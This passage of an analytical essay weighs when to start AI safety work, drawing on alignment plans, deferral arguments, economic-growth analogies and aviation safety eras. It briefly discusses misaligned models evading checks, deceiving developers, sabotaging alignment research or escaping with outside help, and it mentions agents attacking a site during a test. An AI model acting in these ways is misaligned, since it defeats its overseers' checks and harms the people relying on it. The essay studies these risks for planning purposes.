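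The essay also limits its claim to AI of about human-expert ability. With systems that reason much better than people, existing methods may no longer produce an aligned model, and a misaligned one may get around the checks in ways nobody anticipated. *Putting up Bumpers* therefore offers a way to get trustworthy AI systems that can do research, but it doesn't explain how they would align a far more capable successor. Anthropic says only that such systems could speed up safety work and give people more options.

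### A bet on a problem of unknown difficulty

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects outright the idea of handing alignment to AI. It argues that solving alignment probably requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years, and that an AI that could supply that understanding could also strategize and deceive.

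The supplement adds that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one, or from a trap. Developers could keep rejecting plans they found flaws in until the AI produced one too complicated for them to fault, but this would remove only the flaws they could see.

Defenders can answer that much safety research is easier to check than this. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect AI to help soonest with tasks such as running experiments and preparing data. Safety research and work on more capable systems both involve these tasks, so both should speed up at roughly similar rates at first. This answers part of the objection, but nobody knows how much of alignment consists of such tasks, and the critics' argument is about the rest.

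The difficulty of the problem also affects how far a developer can trust a model that passes its checks. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a share m of all training attempts produces a misaligned model, that the checks catch a share d of the misaligned models, and that they never reject an aligned one. The share of models passing the checks that are misaligned is then

m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + (1 − m)].

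If checks catch 95% of misaligned models, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned is about 5% when half of all attempts go wrong, 31% when nine in ten do, and 83% when 99 in 100 do. The same checks can therefore be reassuring if alignment is fairly easy and almost useless if it is very hard. Anthropic acknowledges that repeated retraining could make matters worse by selecting for models that evade the checks.

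*Putting up Bumpers* mainly addresses cases where alignment is moderately difficult. If ordinary training almost always produced an aligned model, the elaborate checks it proposes would be largely unnecessary. If alignment is much harder, the process may never end, or may end with a model that only appears safe. Anthropic would then change plans and explain why the problem seems intractable. The critics doubt that companies would take such a warning seriously.

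### Which problems can wait

Many problems other than alignment look easier to leave for later, because a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make them irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them. On this view, people should work on alignment now and defer everything else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to compress about a century of technological progress into less than ten years, which would force people to make many important and irreversible decisions quickly. They accept that some work can be deferred. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a scientist who searches for new drugs by hand can make a difference only until it does. They also think nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping people's preferences will probably come late, so preparing for them now has limited value,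 though at least a few people should develop expertise.

Other problems will arise before the AI that could solve them. Someone might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. A later, more powerful system couldn't easily undo this, because the people who had seized power would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before that of an AI takeover, since it is easier for AI to help people who already have power than to take over without them.

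Sometimes the opportunity to act on a problem comes well before the problem does. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one had gone nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so mistakes in its successor might last as long.

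A third reason not to wait is that some things take years however clever AI is. Governments have to negotiate treaties, voters have to wait for elections, and officials have to learn enough to make good decisions. If technology moved at ten times its usual pace, a five-year negotiation would span as much technological change as fifty ordinary years. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pressure by imagining the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis sped up by the same factor, so that it lasts 31 hours.

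Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might each promise that, if it reached superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose that the winner would keep 80% of the world's power and resources and the loser would get 20%. Suppose also that each country values a share x at √x, so that each further gain is worth less than the one before. A country that puts its chance of winning at q prefers the agreement if

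q√0.8 + (1 − q)√0.2 > q,

which is true when q is below about 81%. Two evenly matched countries would both sign. A country that thought it had a 90% chance of winning would refuse, and once one of them had won, it would have no selfish reason to share. The numbers are invented, but they show how an agreement can become impossible before the problem it addresses has even appeared.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people can work now to get AI help sooner, for example by collecting the data needed to train a useful system or changing rules that prevent officials from using the best models. Getting that help even a few months earlier could be valuable when everything else is changing so fast.

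*Which questions can't we punt?* argues for deferring more than MacAskill and Moorhouse would. It would mostly postpone work on space governance and the welfare of AI systems, while they think some opportunities in both areas may close early. The two positions are partly compatible, since people could leave the deepest questions about AI consciousness for later and still avoid laws that would be hard to change once those questions were answered.

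Bowman would start a small programme on AI welfare in the first chapter, because he doubts that a company could find a coherent policy if it only reacted later. Some readers thought he gave the subject too much weight. One worried that costly concessions to AI systems would make Anthropic less competitive and slightly worse at safety, and thought the effects on the long-term future mattered far more. Another answered that AI systems learn from how they see other AI systems treated, so early choices could affect both safety and welfare later. A small programme is easy to defend whichever reader is right, but large concessions would need much better evidence.

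### How lead time changes the decision

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. Suppose that the next stage is equally likely to begin in 1, 2, 4 or 8 years. Researchers need three years to develop a remedy for the problem that a forecast says will dominate it, and there is a 60% chance that the forecast has picked the right problem. If they start after s years, the remedy is ready after s + 3 years, and the chance of having a needed remedy in time is

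0.6 × P(T ≥ s + 3),

where T is the number of years until the stage begins. This assumes that the date of the stage reveals nothing about which problem will dominate.

| Work starts | Remedy is ready | Stage dates that leave enough time | Chance of a needed remedy in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | Year 3 | Years 4 and 8 | 30% |
| In one year | Year 4 | Years 4 and 8 | 30% |
| In two years | Year 5 | Year 8 | 15% |
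| In six years | Year 9 | None | 0% |

Starting now gives only a 30% chance of having a needed remedy in time, even though the forecast is more likely right than wrong, because half the time the stage begins before anyone could have finished. Whether the work is worthwhile still depends on the stakes. If that is the only benefit, it has to be worth more than about 3.3 times the cost of the work when researchers start now, and more than about 6.7 times when they start in two years.

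In this example, waiting one year does not reduce the chance that the remedy is ready in time, but only because no possible date falls between years 3 and 4. If the dates were spread evenly over those years, even a short delay would reduce that chance a little. The calculation also does not include any benefit from a late remedy, though one that arrives a year late might be better than none.

Waiting can help if researchers learn something in the meantime. Suppose that any remedy takes three years, and that after one year researchers find out for certain which problem will dominate. They can then work on the right remedy, and their chance of having it in time rises to 50%. If the same information takes two years, the chance is only 25%, which is worse than starting now on a guess that is 60% likely to be right.

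Better tools can also justify waiting if they speed up the work enough. If researchers start in two years and AI helps them finish in two years instead of three, the remedy is ready in year 4 and the chance is again 30%. If AI saves them only six months, they miss that date and the chance falls to 15%. Anyone who proposes to defer a problem until AI can help with it should therefore say how much time they expect AI to save.

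### Measures for any time

Another option is to choose remedies that take less than three years, and Google DeepMind's approach relies heavily on this. Shah and colleagues think Exceptional AGI, matching the top 1% of skilled adults, could plausibly arrive by 2030, but they are very uncertain about the date. They therefore want an "anytime" approach that a developer could put into effect quickly whenever it became necessary. This favours measures that fit how companies already train and run AI models.

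Shah and colleagues propose preparing for misuse and misalignment in parallel. To guard against misuse, a developer would test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If it could, the developer would train it to refuse such requests, monitor its use, restrict access to it and protect it from theft. The developer would then try to break these defences.

The first line of defence against misalignment is to train the model to pursue the right goals, partly by using AI to help people judge its answers. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. The second is to assume that this training has failed and treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

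Monitoring and limits on access are useful against both dangers, so the developer doesn't have to predict which will come first. Some cases also involve both, as when a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it escape.

The earlier illustration shows why quick and general measures are attractive. A remedy that took one year instead of three would be ready for all four possible dates, which raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%. A three-year remedy that worked against whichever problem dominated would raise it from 30% to 50%. However, such measures may also be weaker. A one-year remedy that worked only half the time would bring the chance back to 30%.

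Shah and colleagues also defer some problems, but they choose which ones based on how foreseeable the AI capabilities behind them are. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later because nobody yet knows what it would be able to do. They assume that AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps unless developers suddenly put much more computing power or research into them. Most dangers should then be visible before they arrive, although the time between warning and danger could be short if AI speeds up research. Deferring problems this way also requires safety research to speed up along with other research.

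A deferred problem needs regular review. Shah and colleagues set aside "goal drift", in which an AI system learns so much while working that its goals change, partly because they judged that AI was still too weak at learning new things on the spot. They mentioned ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of that ability. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. This score weakens one of the reasons for setting the problem aside, but it doesn't show that goal drift is now a danger, since a model can do well on puzzles without learning much from long experience.

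DeepMind and Bowman also give somewhat different roles to AI systems that do research. In Bowman's *The Checklist*, these systems are the main hope for aligning superhuman AI. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind treat automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its primary aim. The difference narrows as capability rises, because they too expect AI to eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work of AI safety. For superintelligence, they would rely on "bootstrapping", in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next.

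They point out that only their first line of defence makes this possible. A company might safely contain a misaligned model, but it couldn't rely on that model to do its best to align a successor, and sabotage of such novel research might be hard to detect. Containment alone therefore wouldn't be enough for a developer in Bowman's second chapter.

The anytime approach also leaves important work to others. A company can add a new monitor to its models fairly quickly, but building defences against the best state attackers takes longer, as does negotiating a treaty between governments. Shah and colleagues also leave out slower research, such as using mathematical methods to guarantee how a system will behave, though they think it deserves investment too. Delay matters most for such research. In the earlier illustration, a remedy that took six years would have a 15% chance of being both needed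 and ready in time if researchers started within two years, and no chance if they started later.

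## Analogies from the history of economic growth and technology

To decide when to start work on a safety measure, people need some idea of how soon the next stage will arrive. AI has only a short record, so several writers have compared it to the growth of the world economy, the industrialisation of countries, the spread of electricity, and the way a child grows up. These comparisons support forecasts ranging from an economy that doubles every two weeks to one that takes decades to change.

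A past growth pattern is a guide to AI only if whatever caused it is also at work now. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population. Growth had sped up as the population rose, and the curve went to infinity on 13 November 2026. It described the past well, but growth slowed once people in most countries began to have fewer children. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, recalls such curves as infamous warnings against taking a model too literally.

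Forecasters also have to choose their cases without regard to the outcome. If they collect only inventions that took decades to spread, they will conclude that inventions spread slowly. They should also say where an analogy stops holding. Farm machinery, for example, may be a good guide to how AI takes over parts of a job but a bad guide to what the workers do afterwards.

### Hanson's growth modes

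Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the world economy has grown in a few distinct modes. Within each mode, output doubles at a regular interval until a much faster mode takes over. He fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to 2000, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison. These figures come from the May 2000 revision of his paper:

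| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 145 times |

If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, Hanson combines them as

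(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

The economy switches to the faster mode abruptly when a is large and very gradually when a is close to zero. The best fit for a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry it was 0.094, perhaps because industry and farming helped each other. Industry doesn't dominate until 2020 because this transition is so slow.

Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as one of the earlier modes did. This gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, the economy would become almost seven million times larger in a year.

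The date is much less certain. If each mode lasts for as many doublings of output as an earlier one, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, or will arrive in 2072 based on brain growth. Another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction.

Only two of the three speed-ups describe changes in the economy, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The other compares the output of early humans with the brain size of animals, and Hanson concedes that the two aren't directly comparable. The similarity of the three speed-ups is therefore weaker support for a precise estimate of the next doubling time than it seems.

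The precision of the forecast also depends on the formula. Hanson fitted the same history almost as well with a simple sum of four growth terms, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. Under this formula, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years. When he tested both formulas using only data up to 1900, the sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred formula predicted 22-fold.

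In June 1998, in the mailing-list post *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson expected an economic doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. By December 2000, his estimate was a doubling time of days within a century, although he wrote that the history only "weakly suggests" this.

Growth since then provides a rough check on his preferred formula, which puts the 2020 growth rate halfway between the old mode's rate and the new one's, or about 5.5% a year. World growth in recent years has been closer to 3%. This gap suggests that the formula is inaccurate even for the current mode, though it doesn't rule out a faster mode later.

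### The data behind the modes

Nobody measured world output for most of this period, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population, assuming that consumption per person hardly changed for most of history. Hanson discarded De Long's figures for the years before 10,000 BC as old speculations from a single source. His data for nearly the whole hunting mode are instead two population estimates, one for about two million BC and one he placed at 750,000 BC.

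De Long's later population figures came largely from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argued that many of the atlas's estimates are little more than guesses. He added that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from what they believed about its economy. Estimates of economic growth based on these population figures therefore partly reflect those beliefs.

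Even good data might not reveal separate modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could also explain why modern growth is so much faster than earlier growth. However, Hanson found that a simple accelerating curve, with an average error of 10%, fitted much worse than his modes. Forecasts from such curves also depend heavily on the period used. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts extrapolated one and found that growth up to the year 500 implied infinite output between 1700 and 2000, while growth from 500 to 1000 implied it around 2100.

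The estimate would be more convincing if the next mode had a known cause. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, but this doesn't identify the technology that would start it. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes one candidate, AI that could do nearly all human work. People could then build more "workers" by investing in computers and robots. More output would pay for more of them, which would raise output again.

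The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The limits to explosive growth*, objects that such models depend on a knife-edge assumption. In a simple version, output is AKᵅ, where K is the stock of capital and A is the level of technology. If people reinvest a fixed share s of output and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate

sAKᵅ⁻¹.

Capital's growth rate stays constant if α is exactly 1, falls as capital accumulates if α is lower, and rises without limit if α is higher. The objection is a good one against forecasts of infinite output, but it matters less over a single decade. If α is 0.9, capital has to grow a thousandfold before its growth rate halves. It is uncertain whether AI will replace nearly all human work, and Hanson's earlier transitions don't help answer that question.

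### Rostow's five stages

In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), W. W. Rostow tried to describe one path by which countries become rich. It starts with a traditional society in which most people farm and productivity is low. The country then acquires the preconditions for growth, such as better transport, banks and a capable government. During the take-off, growth becomes normal within two or three decades. In the drive to maturity, modern methods spread through the rest of the economy. The last stage is an age of high mass consumption, when ordinary families can buy cars and household appliances.

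Rostow gave the take-off an unusually clear marker, a rise in investment from 5% or less of national income to more than 10%. If it takes 3.5 units of new capital to produce one more unit of annual output, an economy that invests 5% of its income grows by about 1.4% a year, and one that invests 10% grows by about 2.9%. Investment and growth would both double within a generation, so a take-off should be easy to see.

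Economists had trouble finding this jump. Simon Kuznets, whose complaint about vague stages also applies to AI, compared Rostow's dates with the available national figures. He found that investment generally rose over a longer period, without the sudden doubling Rostow expected, and that growth accelerated less than such a doubling would imply.

Countries industrialised in different ways. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), Alexander Gerschenkron argued that latecomers found substitutes for the preconditions they lacked. British manufacturers could finance early factories largely from private wealth and their own profits. German firms relied more on large banks, and in Russia, where capital was scarcer still, the state raised much of the money through taxes. Latecomers could also borrow technology that Britain had spent decades developing, so they often industrialised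 faster and built larger plants from the start.

Rostow also drew his sequence mainly from countries that had industrialised, which makes it a poor guide to how often the preconditions lead to a take-off. But his account had the great merit of making a prediction about investment that other economists could check.

Gerschenkron's point about latecomers applies to AI more readily than the stages do. A developer that starts late can use published methods, rent better chips or steal a rival's model, so it may spend much less time than the leader did working with weak systems. If the leader had five years to build its security and safety teams before its models became dangerous, a follower might have only one. A staged account based on the leading company could therefore greatly overestimate how long other developers have to prepare.

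### Electricity and "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool and that it will spread through society by much the same process as earlier technologies, not that it is unimportant.

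They divide that process into four parts. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads. All four can happen at the same time, and early users reveal problems that developers then fix, so the parts aren't successive eras.

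Electrification is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little from adding electric power to existing plants. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and organising workers. Firms had to learn this by trial and error.

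Narayanan and Kapoor find limits on speed at every step for AI:

- Invention can slow down when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they once did while neglecting neural networks, or when hardware is too expensive.
- Innovation is slow where mistakes are costly. AlphaZero needed only hours to learn chess, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers couldn't safely let them learn from large numbers of crashes.
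- Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.
- Diffusion may require new laws, or companies with a different structure. It is especially slow where safety is at stake. In a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, they found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old.

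One hospital tool shows why caution can be sensible. It was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool was in effect relying partly on doctors' existing suspicions.

Because of these limits, Narayanan and Kapoor have different safety priorities from Bowman or Amodei. They put job losses, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power ahead of catastrophic misalignment, and point out that the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and political upheaval. They would place most defences against misuse outside the model. To stop fraudulent emails, for example, they would improve filters and browsers, because a model asked to write a persuasive email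 can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud.

Their overall strategy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from events it didn't predict. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and research into how criminals actually use AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone at once.

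This analogy is better than Hanson's in one important respect, because it identifies a cause that plainly still applies, which is that people and organisations change slowly. But its cases are mostly famous technologies that did take decades, and the essay leaves out military AI, where governments might accept more risk to get ahead.

The analogy is weakest for harms that don't require widespread use. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the harm didn't depend on customers adopting them.

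### Can AI speed up its own spread?

Electricity's benefits were delayed while factories were redesigned to use it. The delay could be shorter for AI because an AI system, unlike a generator, might help a firm rewrite its software, train its staff and reorganise their work.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), makes a version of this reply. He accepts that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but thinks slow diffusion will "merely buy us time". Developers measure a model's weaknesses and train the next one to overcome them, often within months. If established firms still can't use AI well, start-ups can help them or take their customers. He also claims that businesses are adopting AI much faster than any earlier technology, though he gives no figures.

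The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Census figures, which allows a rough comparison with earlier technologies. Adoption of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow by a constant factor each year. Here the odds rose from 0.22 to 0.28, or about 46% a year. If that continued, half of firms would use AI in a little over three years and 80% in about seven. That is fast compared with electrification, but the estimate rests on only two figures, and they count a firm that uses AI for a few emails the same as one that has reorganised itself around AI.

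AI is also unlikely to remove every limit. It could draft a hospital's new procedures in an afternoon, but doctors would still need to see how patients fared, and a legislature would still have to decide who is liable for mistakes. The reply is strongest for digital work in firms that can change quickly, where start-ups matter most, and much weaker for medicine and government.

### Growing up

Amodei takes his title from a scene in the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. He thinks humanity is entering the same period, because AI will soon give people enormous power and it is unclear whether their institutions are mature enough to use it. In this analogy, adulthood is the world described in his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which people have dealt with the risks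 and use AI to cure diseases and spread prosperity.

A teenager with a fast car is dangerous because he has power before he has the judgement to use it well, and a society could be in danger for the same reason. Growth curves don't show this mismatch. If the analogy holds, people can reduce the danger either by slowing the growth of AI's power or by improving their institutions more quickly.

The image also implies that the danger is temporary, and this affects what Amodei recommends. If a safer stage is coming, it makes sense to look for ways to gain time. He describes philanthropy, progressive taxation and better data on job losses as ways to do so until AI itself can help restructure the economy.

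But that stage is part of the metaphor, and the essay offers no historical evidence for it. We expect teenagers to grow up because billions have done so, and because their bodies mature whether or not anyone plans it. Nobody has observed a civilisation after it built powerful AI, and the essay's only examples are imaginary.

Amodei says that humanity might end in slavery or destruction. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* summarises the choice as either becoming a mature civilisation or flaming out. This leaves out a third possibility, that people survive but remain in danger because each new technology brings another threat.

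The length of a dangerous period matters a lot even when the yearly risk is small. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one is about 90% over ten years but about 37% over a century. A society that expected the danger to end within a decade might accept emergency powers or a fragile treaty until then, but it would need something much more durable if the danger were permanent.

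AI development also differs from a child's growing up because developers can postpone training a model. In January 2026 Amodei called the transition inevitable. He thought that even slowing AI substantially was untenable, except that democracies might gain a few years by denying chips to authoritarian rivals. By September he was calling for a slower pace.

His essay also contains a more careful analogy. Machines first made farmers more productive, and even when machines did 90% of the work, people could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Eventually machines did nearly everything, and farmers' descendants moved into factories and offices. Amodei expects the analogy to fail at this point because AI, unlike farm machines, may be able to do the new jobs too, and may improve too quickly for people to retrain. Since he states this limit, readers can dispute his forecast without guessing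 what the analogy was meant to show.

### The same ten years

The three analogies that bear most directly on AI give very different pictures of the period from 2026 to 2036:

| Analogy | Change in world output over ten years | Main reason | Implication for safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth modes | About 1.6 times if output doubles every 15 years; no useful upper limit if a new mode begins | Earlier modes gave way to much faster ones | Finish slow preparations before growth accelerates |
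| Normal technology | No figure given; about 1.3 times if growth stays at 3% | Organisations adapt slowly | Build resilience and respond to harms as they appear |
| Adolescence | 2.6 to 6.2 times at the 10% to 20% annual growth Amodei thinks possible | AI becomes better than people at most work within a few years | Impose limited rules now, and buy time |

Rostow's stages don't belong in the table because they give no forecast for AI. Someone could call the present AI boom a take-off, but to make that a forecast, they would have to say which quantity should double and by when.

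Economic growth would eventually show which picture was closest, but it might do so too late to help. In Hanson's illustration of how a new mode could begin, the growth rate rises by only 6% in the first year in which anyone could notice. Growth of 3% would become about 3.2%, which economists would normally attribute to chance. Within six years, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. People who waited for the statistics would not have time to develop a safety measure that took several years.

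Much safety work is useful whichever analogy is right. Better security, early warning systems and more expertise in government would help in a slow transition and become more urgent in a fast one. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish such measures from ones that help only if AI is a normal technology.

The choice of analogy matters most for that last group. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open models, which anyone can download and modify, because they spread power and help more people defend themselves. They accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to be ready to change course. But a government can't recall a model once people around the world have copies. It could stop the next release, which would be enough only if the models already available weren't dangerous.

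## Analogies from aviation safety and nuclear weapons

Aviation is a closer analogy for staged accounts of AI than economic growth or electricity, because aviation safety specialists divide their field's history into eras with different main problems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, teaches this history to governments and airlines.

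### Four eras of aviation safety

In ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), progress in safety consists of four approaches that "roughly align with eras of activity":

| Era | Dates | Where specialists looked for causes | Main remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Early 1900s to late 1960s | Faults in aircraft and equipment | Better aircraft; by the 1950s, also rules and inspections |
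| Human factors | From the early 1970s | Mistakes by individuals | Controls and displays that suit the people using them; other ways to reduce error |
| Organizational | From the mid-1990s | The culture and policies of airlines and other organizations | Routine collection and analysis of safety data |
| Total system | From about 2000 | Gaps between organizations | Safety management systems in companies; national safety programmes; joint work across organizations |

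ICAO gives an end date only for the technical era, and notes that accident investigators still often cite human factors. It also describes each approach as an extension of the one before. Airbus' *Evolution of a Positive Safety Culture* gives much the same sequence, and adds that crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and make decisions together, became standard practice at airlines in the 1980s.

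In 1998, Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden described a similar succession across industry as a whole, with "three ages of safety" focused on technology, human factors and safety management. Derbyshire and Day, who work on quality and safety at the engineering company Nuvia, sum up the belief of the technological age as "fix the machine and all will be well". Hollnagel (2010) drew the ages on a timeline starting with the Industrial Revolution, and attributed the later interest in management to accidents such as the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Chernobyl reactor explosion, both in 1986.

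*Safety management practices have changed significantly over time*, from Australia's radiation safety regulator, ARPANSA, divides the history of safety management into four ages. In the first, engineers thought they could design out technological failures. That lasted until the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor melted down in 1979. A presidential commission blamed people more than equipment, and the human age began. The third age focused on organizations, after the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters. The fourth followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, when investigators looked at how technology, people and organizations interact.

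These accounts agree on the order but not the dates. Human factors became a leading concern in the early 1970s according to ICAO, and in 1979 according to ARPANSA. *The third age of human factors* dates the field itself to the mid-1940s and divides its history into three ages, in which specialists saw people first as too slow and imprecise, then as unreliable, and finally as necessary. Some of the disagreement arises because the accounts cover different subjects (civil aviation, nuclear plants and a research discipline). But a gap of 30 years or more would matter a great deal in a forecast used to decide when to start work.

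The remedies don't fit neatly into the eras either. *Human Factors Strategy*, a briefing note on aviation, traces attention to control and display design back to the Second World War, and realistic flight simulators to the early 1960s. Both dates fall within ICAO's technical era. Software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits arrived in the late 1980s, well into the human-factors era.

### Did the earlier problems go away?

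Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to Boeing figures cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, or about 0.18 per million. The rate therefore fell by about 18% a year in the last decade of the technical era and by about 6% a year afterwards. The comparison is rough, because IATA also counts turboprops and because early jets made few flights.

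The overall rate doesn't show which problems remained. A problem can become dominant even while it shrinks. Suppose technical faults cause 30 accidents a year and human error causes 10. If engineers cut the technical accidents to 3 and better training cuts those from human error to 6, human error's share rises from a quarter to two thirds. ARPANSA describes a similar pattern, in which the human contribution became more apparent as equipment became more reliable.

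Better evidence comes from counts of causes. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) used an American industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants, reported in 1983 and 1984. Of the 387 root causes that investigators identified, 52% were problems with human performance, but 33% were faulty design and 7% were faulty manufacturing. So several years after Three Mile Island, about two fifths of the causes were of a kind that the age of technology had supposedly dealt with.

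Which problem ranks first in these figures depends heavily on how the causes are classified. Deficient procedures or documentation made up 43% of human-performance problems, the largest group, and about 22% of all root causes. A bad procedure written by a manager could count as a human or an organizational failure. Reason considered it organizational. He estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of the root causes, and traced most of the rest to maintenance and to decisions by managers.

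In *I came into safety by accident*, Hale tells Waterson (2017) about a similar experience in British industry. Electricity boards asked his institute to study accidents that they assumed had happened because workers failed to follow procedures. The researchers found that the switchgear had no standard layout, so "on" might be up, down or to one side. The designers admitted that they had given the matter no thought. The accidents had looked like human error, but now they looked like the result of bad design.

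Aviation's eras also overlap. The cover article of the Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* for May 1999 was about aviation's struggle with human-factors accidents, several years after ICAO's organizational era had begun. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* still credits new technology in each generation of aircraft with much of the continuing decline in fatal accidents. Airbus has an interest in crediting technology it sells, but its claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that technical work had mostly finished by 1970.

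Airlines also differed greatly at any one time. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best, a 42-fold difference, according to Reason (1997). He thought safety culture explained most of the difference. A description of the era based on the best airlines would have been inaccurate for the worst.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

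Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. They happened nearly two decades into the total-system era, by ICAO's dates, yet their causes included the kinds of problems associated with every era.

The aircraft had new software that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, an old-fashioned technical fault that allowed a single faulty reading to activate it repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, but had left the software out of their manuals. The company also had a commercial reason to avoid changes that would require expensive simulator training. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In September 2020, a committee of the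 House of Representatives blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and poor oversight by the FAA.

This case shows that an old problem can return, although one case can't establish how often causes combine like this. Engineers knew long before 2018 not to let one faulty part endanger an aircraft, but that knowledge didn't protect passengers because Boeing underestimated how dangerous the software could be.

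A safety measure can also create new risks. ICAO cites reinforced cockpit doors, which airlines fitted to keep attackers out but can affect the safe operation of the aircraft. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

A planner who uses aviation as a guide to AI should therefore expect new problems to arise while the old ones remain. It would be a mistake for companies to move most of their effort from misuse to loss of control when a new stage begins, and the aviation record gives them no reason to do so.

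### Named after the accidents

The 2013 edition of ICAO's manual had only three eras, with the organizational era continuing to the present. The 2018 edition added the total-system era and dated it from the start of the century, more than a decade before the 2013 edition was published. A slide in ICAO's *Safety Management Systems (SMS) Course* (2008) calls the sequence "the evolution of safety thinking", which is more accurate because the eras reflect changes in where specialists looked for problems, usually after disasters.

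Reason's 1990 paper comes closest to being an exception. Several years before ICAO's organizational era, he argued that the greatest dangers now came from bad decisions by managers and designers that lay dormant until something triggered them, rather than from broken components or isolated mistakes. But he inferred this from disasters that had already happened, including Chernobyl, Challenger, the Bhopal chemical leak and the Zeebrugge ferry capsizing. Aviation could learn from other industries' accidents, but that isn't the same as predicting a problem before anyone has had it.

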